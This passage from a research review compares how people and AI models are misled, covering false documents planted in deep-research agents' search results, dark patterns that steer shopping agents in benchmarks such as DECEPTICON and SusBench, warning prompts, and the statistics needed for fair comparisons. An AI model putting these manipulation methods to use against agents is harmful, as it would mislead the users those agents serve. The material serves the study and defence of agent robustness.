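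Gemma-2-27B's results show why the two underlying rates should always accompany d′. With the warning, the model left alone 48% of the false notices, up from 28%, and 8% of the genuine ones, up from 1%. The difference between the two rates widened from 27 to 40 points, which suggests improvement, but d′ fell from about 1.74 to 1.36 because a move from 1% to 8% changes d′ more than a move from 28% to 48%. The 1% figure rests on about two notices. A firm that knows the cost of a lost payment and of an ignored notice can use the rates themselves to decide whether the warning is worthwhile.

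People and models have to do the same task to be compared, so people's ratings of headlines can't serve as a baseline for an agent's actions.

### False conclusions in research reports

Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write long reports, which are harder to score for being misled than a payment or a multiple-choice answer. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by choosing one false conclusion in advance for each of 100 research tasks. They generated documents supporting it and inserted them into the agents' search results. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just quoted or rebutted it. A model scored the reports, and it agreed with human judges 99.7% of the time on a sample of 300.

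On average across two open-source agent frameworks running three models each, 54.7% of reports reached the false conclusion when a document was planted, compared with none when it wasn't. The 0% is a useful control because it shows that agents don't invent that claim unprompted, but it covers only one specific error per task. The same reports could have contained many other mistakes.

Neither adding documents beyond the first nor changing their position in the search results made much difference. Documents that looked like research papers misled the agents more often than social media posts did (61% versus 37.5%). Timing had the largest effect. Adoption was 40.5% when the document arrived before the research began, 44.2% when it arrived partway through, and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. A human group would need to see the document at the same stage, because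 people who find a doubtful paper days before they write have time to come across something that contradicts it.

Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools had each classified as misleading when asked to check them. Three of those models also powered the agents, which often endorsed the same documents' conclusions when writing reports. A fair human comparison for the 54.7% would therefore come from people who are writing reports and have not been asked to check the document, rather than from a fact-checking quiz.

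Another weakness of the adoption rate, as of any score based only on false material, is that an agent could reach 0% by ignoring every unfamiliar source. In one of the frameworks, a prompt telling agents to verify their evidence lowered adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. The agents may have become better at telling true evidence from false, or more reluctant to use any surprising evidence. Planting some documents that support surprising but true conclusions would help show which.

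### Repeated answers, items and runs

If 50 people each handle 20 notices, the study has 1,000 answers but much less information than 1,000 people would provide. A trusting person tends to err again and again. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 345 independent ones. An analysis that treats them as 1,000 will report too narrow a margin of error and may find differences that aren't there.

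Items also vary in difficulty, as the phishing emails at UC San Diego Health did. Two emails may determine the result of a ten-email test, and recruiting more people won't fix that. Giving people and the model the same items removes part of the problem, because a hard item is often hard for both. But the test still needs many different emails to support a claim about phishing in general.

Running a model many times on one item, like asking one person the same question repeatedly, mostly shows how consistent the answers to that item are. Results can also vary when a model is retrained. When Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist false notices, they repeated the training three times. When tested without first having to rate the notices, the trained versions took harmful actions 27 percentage points less often on average than versions trained only on genuine notices. The results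 differed so much between runs that the 95% interval ranged from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase, and a single run could have suggested either a large success or a failure.

A regression can handle people and items together:

log-odds of an error = a + b × misleading + g × model + k × (misleading × model) + person effect + item effect

Here "misleading" is 1 for misleading material and 0 for the clean control, and "model" is 1 for the AI model and 0 for people. The term g measures how much worse the model does than people on clean material, and k measures how much more the misleading element harms the model than people. A claim that the model is easier to mislead depends on k, but many papers test only whether the two failure rates differ. Because k is in log-odds, it can disagree with a simple subtraction of percentages when people and models have very different error rates on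 clean material, as they did on CALVI.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose that a misleading design catches people 32.5% of the time and an agent 27.5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.325 × 0.675 + 0.275 × 0.725] ÷ 0.05²

or about 1,300 independent trials. In the simplest design, that means 1,300 people doing one task each. If each person does ten tasks and the correlation between their answers is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the human group needs about 2,500 trials from 250 people. That is often the cheaper option, but a researcher who ignored the correlation would recruit 130 people and have far too few.

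Comparing susceptibility takes more trials because the clean control adds random error. If both groups have a 5% error rate on the clean version, detecting the same five-point difference requires about 1,600 trials in each of four conditions. Large differences require far fewer, with about 80 independent trials per group being enough to tell 40% from 20%.

The worked example of people and a model sorting notices has the same difficulty. If the people and the model were each scored on 100 false and 100 true notices, the difference of 0.06 in d′ would have a margin of error of about ±0.54, so the data would be consistent with the model being clearly worse than people or clearly better.

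### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

A small study can easily miss a difference that exists. Suppose that 30 of 100 people and 34 of 100 agent runs fall for a trick, with every trial independent. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.54), but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 7 points in the agent's favour to 15 points against it, so the result doesn't show that the agent performs like a person. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between agents and 29 people in *SusBench*, and their result needs the same caution.

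In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) searched one psychology journal for "no effect" and found the phrase in 108 articles, almost all of which relied on a non-significant result. The remedy is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then use two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to see whether the data rule out one that large. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the chosen limits.

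With limits of 5 points either way, the study of 100 people and 100 runs fails the test, so its result is inconclusive. Suppose a larger study with 2,000 independent trials per group finds rates of 30% and 31%. The interval for the difference runs from about −1.4 to 3.4 points. This is inside the limits, so the researcher can call the two rates equivalent for practical purposes. With enough trials, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

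Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than finding a difference of the same size. If both true rates are 30%, a study needs about 1,440 independent trials per group for an 80% chance of confirming that the two rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. A firm that only wants to know whether its agent is no worse than its staff can test against the upper limit alone, which takes fewer trials.

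The limits within which two groups count as equal should depend on the consequences of an error. A five-point difference may be trivial for unwanted warranties but intolerable for large payments. Tomek and colleagues recommend that researchers state their limits prominently and justify them. If researchers chose the limits after seeing the results, they could make almost any two groups pass as equal.

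A p-value can also mislead because it measures something different from the score beside it. On charts that used the wrong format for their data, such as a line joining unrelated categories, the distortion moved GPT-4o's answers an average of half an option further from the correct one, but the test for a change in its answers gave p = 0.47. On charts with stretched or squashed proportions, the added error was only 0.02 of an option, but the test gave p = 0.03. Mahbub and colleagues used a test that detects consistent shifts in one direction. If a distortion pushes some answers too high and others too low, the shifts can cancel out in the test while the errors add up in the score.

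## Two tests of deceptive web design that reached different conclusions

Two 2025 studies tested people and AI agents on websites with dark patterns. *DECEPTICON*, by Cuvin and colleagues, concluded that dark patterns steer agents far more often than they steer people, while *SusBench*, by Guo and colleagues, found that people and agents avoided them about equally well. Both studies tested participants who had not been told about the dark patterns, and both included agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

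The table below compares the two tests. A steering rate is the share of tasks in which a person or agent did what the dark pattern promoted, such as buying a warranty. Guo and colleagues report that people avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time and agents 62.4% to 68.3% of the time, so their steering rates are 100% minus those figures.

| | *DECEPTICON* | *SusBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | Generated sites (600 tasks) and saved copies of real sites (100 tasks) | 55 live sites with dark patterns added (313 tasks) |
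| People | 200, online, about 1,600 task attempts | 29, in person, 10 to 20 tasks each |
| What people were told | Only the task | That it was a simulated online shopping experiment |
| Agents | Six, on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 | Five, on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 (two agents) and OpenAI's computer-use model |
| Clean control | Yes, for the generated sites | None reported |
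| What counts as failure | The dark pattern's outcome occurs, whether or not the task succeeds | Choosing the promoted option, or never opening hidden details |
| Runs with no response to the dark pattern | Included | Excluded |
| Steering rate, people | 31.0% (generated), 33.4% (real) | 32.5% |
| Steering rate, agents | 59.6% to 78.5% (generated), 55.0% to 71.4% (real) | 31.7% to 37.6% |

The human rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the ranges of the agents' rates don't overlap. The choice of models can't explain the difference between the agents' rates. GPT-5 had a steering rate of 70.8% on the generated sites in *DECEPTICON* and 31.7% in *SusBench*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 75.6% and 36.2%.

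Chance can't explain the different conclusions either. Judging from the margins of error in Guo and colleagues' results, their participants completed about 300 scorable tasks. By a rough calculation, the difference between people and any one agent is therefore uncertain by about 9 points either way. Showing that people and an agent are equal would take an equivalence test and more data, but a 40-point gap like GPT-5's in *DECEPTICON* would have been obvious.

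### The human rates agree partly by coincidence

The two studies tested quite different groups of people. Cuvin and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, paid them $15 an hour and gave them the same interface as the agents. These participants averaged just under two minutes per task. Guo and colleagues tested participants in a meeting room on a university campus. The median age in this group was 25, the oldest participant was 37, and nearly all shopped online at least once a week. Guo and colleagues warn that other people may be easier to mislead, citing earlier research on older and less educated consumers.

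The two tests contain different dark patterns, so it may not be reassuring that such different people had nearly the same steering rate. The *SusBench* rate depends heavily on one pattern, called hidden information. For this pattern, Guo and colleagues added a line such as "See extra fee of the product" and recorded a failure if the shopper never clicked on it. Someone who would have paid the fee anyway, or who assumed that the checkout would show it, still failed. People failed 82.4% of these tasks and agents 85% to 92%.

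Excluding hidden information and weighting the other eight types equally lowers the *SusBench* steering rate to about 24% for people and 22% to 28% for agents. The human rate then no longer matches the one in *DECEPTICON*. People and agents remain close, though, so this strict definition of failure doesn't explain why Guo and colleagues found them similar.

The table shows where the two tests disagree by comparing steering rates for the types of deceptive design that match most closely. The *DECEPTICON* rates are from its generated sites.

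| Type of dark pattern | People, *DECEPTICON* | Agents, *DECEPTICON* | People, *SusBench* | Agents, *SusBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added or preselected extras | 54.5% | 50% to 86% | 55.9% | 63% to 87% |
| Misleading wording and buttons | 23.3% | 47% to 66% | 22.7% | 19% to 26% |
| Forced action | 33.8% | 46% to 72% | 8.3% | 8% to 17% |
| Social proof | 17.7% | 60% to 94% | 9.1% | 6% to 7% |

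The *SusBench* figures for misleading wording and buttons are averages across three types: confusing questions, guilt-inducing wording, and greater prominence for the promoted button. Forced action means presenting an unrelated step, such as downloading an app, as if it were required.

The two tests gave closely matching results for added and preselected extras, such as the ticked warranty box. In both, people accepted them more than half the time, and most agents did worse. All five agents in *SusBench* had higher steering rates than people on this type, but with about 30 trials each, none of the differences was statistically significant. On the other three types, agents did much worse in *DECEPTICON* than in *SusBench*.

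*DECEPTICON* also includes two types with no close match in *SusBench*: urgency, such as a countdown timer, and obstruction, which makes the user's preferred choice take more work. Obstruction had steering rates of 86% to 100% for agents and 44% for people. Leaving both types out lowers GPT-5's rate only to about 65% and keeps people's at about 30%, so they explain little of the gap.

### Social proof

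Social proof means citing other people's supposed choices to influence someone. On tasks that used it, Cuvin and colleagues report a steering rate of at least 60% for every agent, whereas no agent in *SusBench* exceeded 8%. Much of the difference probably comes from what the social proof was promoting.

In *SusBench*, the deceptive design usually promoted an extra that the user hadn't asked for. One of Guo and colleagues' templates describes a pop-up claiming that 99% of customers choose the protection plan, with one button to add protection and another labeled "no thanks". An agent that buys only what is on its shopping list will decline, whether or not it believes the claim.

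In *DECEPTICON*, social proof includes testimonials and messages about how many people are viewing an item. Cuvin and colleagues compare its effect to that of urgency, since both bias an agent's choice. One of their urgency tasks asks for "the best Air Fryer", and a pop-up warns that Air Fryer B will soon be gone. If the product pages don't show which is best, the agent needs another basis for choosing. Popularity is weak evidence of quality, provided the agent has no reason to think the site invented it.

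The clean control doesn't show how many agents would have bought the promoted product anyway. No person or agent reached the promoted outcome on the clean sites, but somebody would presumably have bought Air Fryer B without the pop-up unless something else on the page always ruled it out. The scoring may have had no way to record a steered purchase once the dark pattern was removed. If so, some of the purchases counted as steering had nothing to do with the dark pattern.

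That would not explain why people did so much better than agents, because both did the same tasks. People may have learned to discount such messages. One of Guo and colleagues' participants described an automatic instinct to close anything that pops up, "even if it's good for me". If people ignore popularity claims by habit while agents treat them as information, agents would do worse than people when free to choose a product, but just as well when they only have to decline an extra. The two tests' findings about social proof could then both be correct.

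A newer test fits this explanation. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and wrote requests that each had exactly one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. They gave some of the other products advantages such as sponsored positions, discount badges or low-stock messages. When they added only scarcity and popularity messages, GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, bought the best product 59 times out of 60, compared with 60 out of 60 without them. This result doesn't settle the matter, because the model is newer than any in the 2025 tests and all the messages were true.

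### Were the tasks built to fool agents?

Cuvin and colleagues had an AI system add a dark pattern to a website, and an agent then attempted the task. They ran only one round of this, so the system never revised a dark pattern in response to an agent's attempt. Such revisions could have tilted the test against agents by making the tasks harder for them.

The human checks that removed almost 70% of the candidate tasks are more open to doubt. If a checker judged a dark pattern faulty because an agent avoided it, the remaining tasks would be unusually good at fooling agents. The published criteria don't rule this out.

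The 100 tasks on real sites are better evidence. Companies designed the dark patterns on these sites for human customers, yet they steered agents almost as often as those on the generated sites. Cuvin and colleagues used an AI system to find them, but that would favour dark patterns an AI system can recognise, which agents should find easier to avoid. The results also make it unlikely that agents did badly on the generated sites just because those sites looked artificial. However, the real-site tasks have no control version without dark patterns, because the researchers couldn't remove them from the saved pages.

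### Agent software and failed runs

An agent consists of a language model and the software that shows it web pages and carries out its actions. Cuvin and colleagues ran four of their six agents on a simple program adapted from an earlier research agent, while Guo and colleagues ran three of theirs on Browser Use, a widely used open-source program. Cuvin and colleagues also tested Browser Use, with OpenAI's o3, and found a steering rate of 59.6% on the generated sites, lower than the 70.8% to 78.5% for the agents on the simple program but far above the 31.7% to 36.2% for the Browser Use agents in *SusBench*. The software may therefore explain part of the gap, although Guo and colleagues didn't test o3.

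Other evidence confirms that an agent's software can affect how easily it is misled. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, tested six agent programs on purpose-built shopping, news, streaming and health sites. A single dark pattern steered them 41% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between programs, and those best at completing tasks were the easiest to steer.

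Both tests included OpenAI's and Anthropic's own computer-use agents. An appendix to *DECEPTICON* reports results for these two agents on 60 tasks. Their steering rates were far below those of the paper's main agents.

| Agent | *DECEPTICON*, all runs | *DECEPTICON*, without failed runs | *SusBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 41.7% | 68% | 36.3% |
| Anthropic's computer-use agent | 46.6% | 64% | 37.6% |

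With only 60 tasks, the figures for all runs have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so they don't show a clear difference between the two tests for either agent. But in *DECEPTICON*, OpenAI's agent failed in 38.3% of runs and Anthropic's in 27.6%, apparently without completing the task or triggering the dark pattern. Cuvin and colleagues count such runs in the agent's favour, even though an agent that gets stuck on the home page, for example, has no chance to buy an unwanted warranty.

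Guo and colleagues instead exclude runs in which the agent never responded to the dark pattern, which were 6% to 13% of the agents' tasks. Removing all the failed runs from *DECEPTICON* gives the figures in the middle column, and the gap between the tests reappears. These figures are probably too high, since in some of the failed runs the agent may have reached the dark pattern and avoided it before going wrong elsewhere. The comparable rates must lie between the first two columns, and that range is too wide to show whether the two tests agree on these agents.

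OpenAI's agent also often stopped to ask for confirmation. *SusBench* used another model to answer for the user and approve the agent's requests for permission. A person supervising the agent might have refused some of them.

### Screenshots, page code and step limits

The information an agent gets from a page affects which dark patterns mislead it. In *SusBench*, the OpenAI and Anthropic agents worked only from screenshots, while Browser Use also read the page's code. On pop-up advertisements, the screenshot agents had a steering rate of 34.5%, compared with 0% to 7% for Browser Use. Guo and colleagues found that some pop-ups had hard-to-see close buttons, but Browser Use drew boxes around them.

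Those boxes could also mislead the agents. On advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, Browser Use had steering rates of 31% to 55%, compared with 16% for the screenshot agents. In some cases, the box enclosed the fake button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. The differences between individual agents weren't statistically significant for any type, but these cases show how the software could produce such differences.

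Cuvin and colleagues tested one model, GLM-4.5V, with different kinds of input. Its steering rate was 65% with labelled screenshots and 45% with the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. Most of Ersoy and colleagues' agents also became easier to steer when they could see the page. The form of input can change results by about 20 points, but it probably doesn't explain why one test's rates are twice the other's, because most agents in both *DECEPTICON* and *SusBench* received labelled screenshots.

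Cuvin and colleagues also stopped each agent after 15 actions. That was enough for clean tasks, of which the main agents completed about 99% or more, but it may have been too few for some obstruction tasks, where avoiding the dark pattern takes extra actions. However, an agent that ran out of actions before checkout would usually not make the unwanted purchase either, so the limit may have lowered the steering rates as often as it raised them.

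Agents can do badly even when they have plenty of steps. Li and colleagues allowed 250 steps per run, and no run reached the limit. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of tasks in clean marketplaces but in only 17.3% when the marketplaces promoted other products.

### What the published data can separate

The disagreement could come from the agent software or from the tasks themselves. The models, chance and the treatment of hidden fees don't explain it, and artificial-looking pages are unlikely to. The data can't fully separate the two possible causes, because only two agents took both tests and they failed too often in one of them.

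The results by type of deceptive design suggest that the two tests reached different conclusions because their tasks differed. Their results nearly match on preselected extras but differ by more than 50 points on social proof. The task with preselected extras is much the same in both tests, a ticked box for something unwanted, while "social proof" covers different tasks in each. If the software in *DECEPTICON* had made agents generally easier to steer, they should have done worse there on preselected extras too. Software could still have affected some types more than others, as it did with pop-ups.

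An inexpensive experiment would help explain why the two tests disagree. Someone could run Browser Use with GPT-5 on a sample of the *DECEPTICON* tasks and record whether each run completed the task cleanly, completed it with the unwanted outcome, or did neither. If the steering rate stayed near 70%, the tasks would be the likely reason, and if it fell towards 30%, the software would be.

For now, saying that agents are twice as easy to mislead as people overgeneralizes from *DECEPTICON*. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), for instance, cites it for the claim that deceptive designs mislead agents "far more often than human users". Saying that agents are about as careful as people likewise overgeneralizes from *SusBench*, and Guo and colleagues don't consider that level of care good enough, since they want agents to do better than people.

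### Model size and reasoning

Cuvin and colleagues also report that more capable models were easier to steer. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and three reasoning limits for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted reaching the user's goal as success, even if it came with an unwanted extra.

| Model and setting | Success rate | Steering rate |
|---|---|---|
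| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 11.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 11.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 23.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 38.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 reasoning tokens | 16.4% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2,048 tokens | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 tokens | 26.9% | 71.2% |

Larger models may have been steered more often only because more of their runs got far enough for the dark pattern to mislead them. The smallest Qwen model's success and steering rates add up to 55.5%, so in at least 44% of its runs it neither reached the goal nor triggered the dark pattern. Of the runs that reached either outcome, the dark pattern steered at least 79% for the smallest model (77% using the 38.5% steering rate given in the paper's text) and at least 74% for the largest.

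In other results too, the models that failed less often were misled more often. Among the open models that Cuvin and colleagues tested separately, Nemotron Nano failed in 70% of runs and had a steering rate of 23.3%, while GLM-4.5V failed in 10% and had a steering rate of 65%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a small Qwen model completed 6.5% of tasks and clicked on something deceptive in 2%, while UI-TARS completed 43.5% and clicked on something deceptive in 23.5%.

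The result for reasoning is harder to dismiss. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's limit rose from 2,048 to 16,384 reasoning tokens, its steering rate rose by 13.5 points and its success rate fell by 11.6 points. Failed runs can't explain this, because excluding any runs that ended in neither outcome at the higher limit would make the steering rate among the rest even higher.

Cuvin and colleagues' air fryer task suggests how longer reasoning could do harm. With 256 tokens for reasoning, the model closed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different fryer. With about 16,000, it also closed the pop-up, but later referred back to it as a possible clue that Air Fryer B was worthwhile, and bought that one. For o3, the steering rate barely changed, from 67.2% at low reasoning effort to 70.2% at high effort. That three-point change means little, because the main comparison gives 59.6% for o3 at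 low effort, and the two low-effort figures differ by more than that.

Li and colleagues found the opposite trend in 2026. With all their steering methods switched on in the general shop, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. At low effort, the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, bought it in 11.7% and 0% of tasks, respectively. The older GPT-5 and GPT-4o also scored 0%.

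Differences in scoring explain part of this contradiction. Getting stuck improves an agent's result on *DECEPTICON*'s steering rate but worsens it on Li and colleagues' measure, which requires the right purchase. On success rate, the larger Qwen models did better in *DECEPTICON* too. But scoring can't explain all of GPT-5.6-Sol's improvement from extra reasoning, because even at low effort the model bought the best product every time when the shop promoted nothing.

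### Warnings that only the agents received

Cuvin and colleagues tried two ways of protecting agents. In one, they used the system prompt to define the main kinds of dark pattern, give examples and tell the agent to avoid them. In the other, they gave the agent advice about the particular kind on the website it was using. The table shows steering rates on the generated sites.

| | No warning | General warning | Advice on the specific type |
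|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 59.6% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 60.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 64.1% | 46.6% |
| People | 31.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The general warning lowered the steering rate by 12 points on average, and the specific advice lowered it by 29. The agents' average success rate also rose, from 23.4% with no warning to 42.6% with the general warning and 58.3% with the specific advice, so giving up doesn't explain the lower steering rates.

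The last column is a best case because Cuvin and colleagues assumed that a second model would always identify the dark pattern correctly. When they tested four models on this job, each found a dark pattern at some point in 63% to 73% of the tasks. Some of the advice also came close to giving away the answer. For urgency and social proof, the advice was to choose any other item without the dark pattern. An agent following that rule would reject a product that really is popular or nearly sold out, and no results on clean sites show how often this would happen.

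Even with advice, some agents recognised a trick but still went along with it. One agent shopping for a vinyl cutter called a "HOT DEAL!" pop-up a pressured sales tactic, then added the product to its basket because the deal might save money.

No group of people received either kind of warning. GPT-5's 39.4% is fairly close to people's 31.0%, but the agent had been told which trick to expect, while the people had not been told there was one. Warned people would probably have done better, as they did in the phishing experiment by Parsons and colleagues. Cuvin and colleagues' data show that warnings help agents, but not whether they narrow the gap with people. To find out, researchers would have to give the same warnings to a second group of participants.

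More specific instructions helped in Ersoy and colleagues' test as well. The most effective prompts gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular dark pattern, but even these reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average. Shi, Fang and Chen also concluded in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) that prompt instructions are often not enough.

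### Agents from 2026

Newer models seem harder to steer. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna on the websites that Ersoy and colleagues had built. A single dark pattern steered it in 29.5% of tasks, compared with an average of 41% for the earlier agents. The agent software was also different, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from the model. When several dark patterns appeared together, they steered GPT-5.6-Luna in 54.4% of tasks.

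Yang and colleagues also tried the general warning from *DECEPTICON*. It lowered the rate for single dark patterns to 17.0% without reducing the share of tasks the agent completed. With several dark patterns, it lowered the rate only to 50.0%. On Shi, Fang and Chen's shopping tasks, the rate fell from 37.5% to 26.7%, and the completion rate fell from 47.6% to 43.8%.

The 29.5% does not show that agents have caught up with humans, because the human rates of 31% to 33% come from other tasks, and results can vary widely between tests. GPT-5's rate differed by 39 points between the two 2025 tests.

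Li and colleagues also found that newer agents remain vulnerable to methods that neither 2025 test examined in the same way. For GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort, sponsored listings alone reduced purchases of the best product from 100% to 63.3%, more than any other method tested. In another experiment, moving one inferior product into a sponsored position near the top raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60. Agents had looked at the product in 45 of the 60 runs when it was in its normal place, so being easier to find only partly explains the increase.

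Instructions to search widely and check before buying raised GPT-5.6-Terra's share of best purchases only from 11.7% to 30.0%. Software that made the model write down the user's criteria first, and offered a tool for checking its evidence before buying, raised the share to 66.7%.

The hardest tasks had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort found the best product in 90% of runs without steering methods, but in none of the 50 runs with them. In those 50 runs, it always bought an acceptable product from the first page. Many shoppers would probably do the same, even with filters and sorting available, but neither Li and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested people.

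## Whether people and models are misled by the same things

An agent that fails as often as people do may still fail on different items. Suppose a firm shows the same 100 fraudulent invoices to its clerks and to an agent. There are 30 that most of the clerks would pay, and the agent also pays 30. The clerks may have paid the invoices that copied a familiar supplier's layout, while the agent paid the ones with an urgent note from the managing director. Although the rates match, it could easily be wrong to excuse one of the agent's payments on the grounds that the clerks would have made it too.

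The similar rates in *SusBench* have the same limitation, because even a rate for one type of dark pattern doesn't show whether people and agents failed on the same pages.

### Measuring error overlap

Error overlap is the degree to which people and models fail on the same items, beyond what their error rates predict. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured it for image recognition with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two people rate the same material alike. The calculation starts with the share of items on which both sides succeed or both fail, p_o. It then subtracts the share expected by chance, p_e, and divides by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

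κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

If the clerks and the agent each handle 70 of the 100 invoices correctly, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the invoices by chance alone. The table shows two ways their two sets of 30 failures could overlap.

| | 9 shared failures | 24 shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 9 | 24 |
| Only the clerks fail | 21 | 6 |
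| Only the agent fails | 21 | 6 |
| Both succeed | 49 | 64 |
| Agreement (p_o) | 58% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.71 |

Chance alone would produce nine shared failures, since 30% of 30 is 9. If the clerks and the agent shared no failures, kappa would be −0.43, meaning that they tend to fail on different invoices.

Kappa can be low even when people make every error that the agent makes. If the agent paid only 10 of the invoices, all among the 30 that the clerks paid, kappa would be 0.41, the highest value possible with those error rates. A report should therefore also give the number of shared failures.

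Mixing clean and misleading items can make kappa too high. Suppose a test has 50 genuine invoices, which everyone handles correctly, and 50 fraudulent ones, of which the clerks and the agent each pay 30. If their failures on the fraudulent invoices are unrelated, about 18 will coincide by chance. Kappa is then 0 for the fraudulent invoices but 0.43 for the whole test, only because both handle the genuine invoices correctly. Researchers who want to know whether the same deceptions work on people and models should calculate kappa on the misleading items alone.

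People also differ from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes, kappa between pairs of people averaged only 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A model with a kappa of 0.45 on that test would match a person's errors almost as closely as another person does on average, although 0.45 looks low on a scale that ends at 1.

Even a high kappa doesn't prove that people and a model fail for the same reason. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same output. Low overlap is more informative, because two systems that worked the same way should fail on the same items.

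### How alike errors are in general

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image classifiers with people and found little overlap in their errors, with kappas close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The classifiers' errors overlapped with one another even more than different people's errors did. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer vision models on distorted images. Kang and colleagues found that different kinds of model agreed most with people under different viewing conditions, so kappa also depends on how people see the images.

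The subjects people find hardest can be the ones current models find easiest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people did best on questions about images (84% correct) and worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%), while models did best on mathematics and algorithms (98%) and worst on images (83%). People and models answered different sets of questions, all designed to make models fail, so only the order of the subjects is comparable. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the person's mistake rather than a fault in the question.

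*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found much closer agreement between people and models on everyday reasoning problems. They often succeeded or failed on the same problems, even when two versions of a problem differed by one word. How much their errors overlap therefore depends on the task, and results from images or puzzles can't show whether the same false invoices or web pages mislead both people and models.

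### Repeated statements

Repetition makes statements seem truer to people, and an early study found the same average effect in a language model. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) tested 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated with GPT-3, using 100 statements such as "The Ohio Penguins are a baseball team". Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, importance, interest or sentiment, then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first. Both people and GPT-3 gave higher truth ratings to statements they had earlier rated for something other than truth. Repetition did not raise ratings of importance, interest or sentiment in either group.

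GPT-3 kept no memory between prompts, so the researchers listed its earlier ratings at the top of the second prompt. This was an important difference from the human condition, in which people had to rely on what they remembered.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four newer, small models on the same 100 statements. Each model acted as a social media user and saw five short feeds, with one statement appearing in all five. The model then rated that statement and three new ones. The table shows how much repetition changed the rating of a statement that would otherwise have been rated neutral. An asterisk marks changes that are unlikely to be due to chance.

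| | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | +0.26* | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| GPT-3, 2023 | +0.54* | 0.00 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.87* | +0.88* | +0.35* | +0.59* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.91* | +1.00* | +0.64* | +0.45* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.26* | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.23* |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.12* | −0.07* |

The 2023 ratings used a six-point scale and the later ones a seven-point scale, so small differences in size mean little, but the patterns clearly differ. Repetition raised all of Qwen's ratings, which suggests that the model rated anything familiar more highly, while GPT-5-nano's truth ratings hardly changed.

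Bouleimen and colleagues consider Gemma the closest to people because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings in their main analysis, which averages over all the statements. But people's other ratings didn't rise at all in 2023. On the measure in the table, Llama is closer to people than Gemma is. A claim that one of these models is "human-like" is therefore weak, because it depends on the analysis.

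The 2026 study tested no new people, and it repeated each statement five times, whereas the 2023 study showed it once. Its results show that the 2023 result doesn't hold for every model and setting, but they can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the new design.

People and models can also disagree widely about single statements even when their average ratings are similar. Before any repetition, people gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0 out of 6, while GPT-3 gave it 6.0. For the statement about the Ohio Penguins, people's average was 3.7 and GPT-3's was 1.6.

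### Persuasion in online debates

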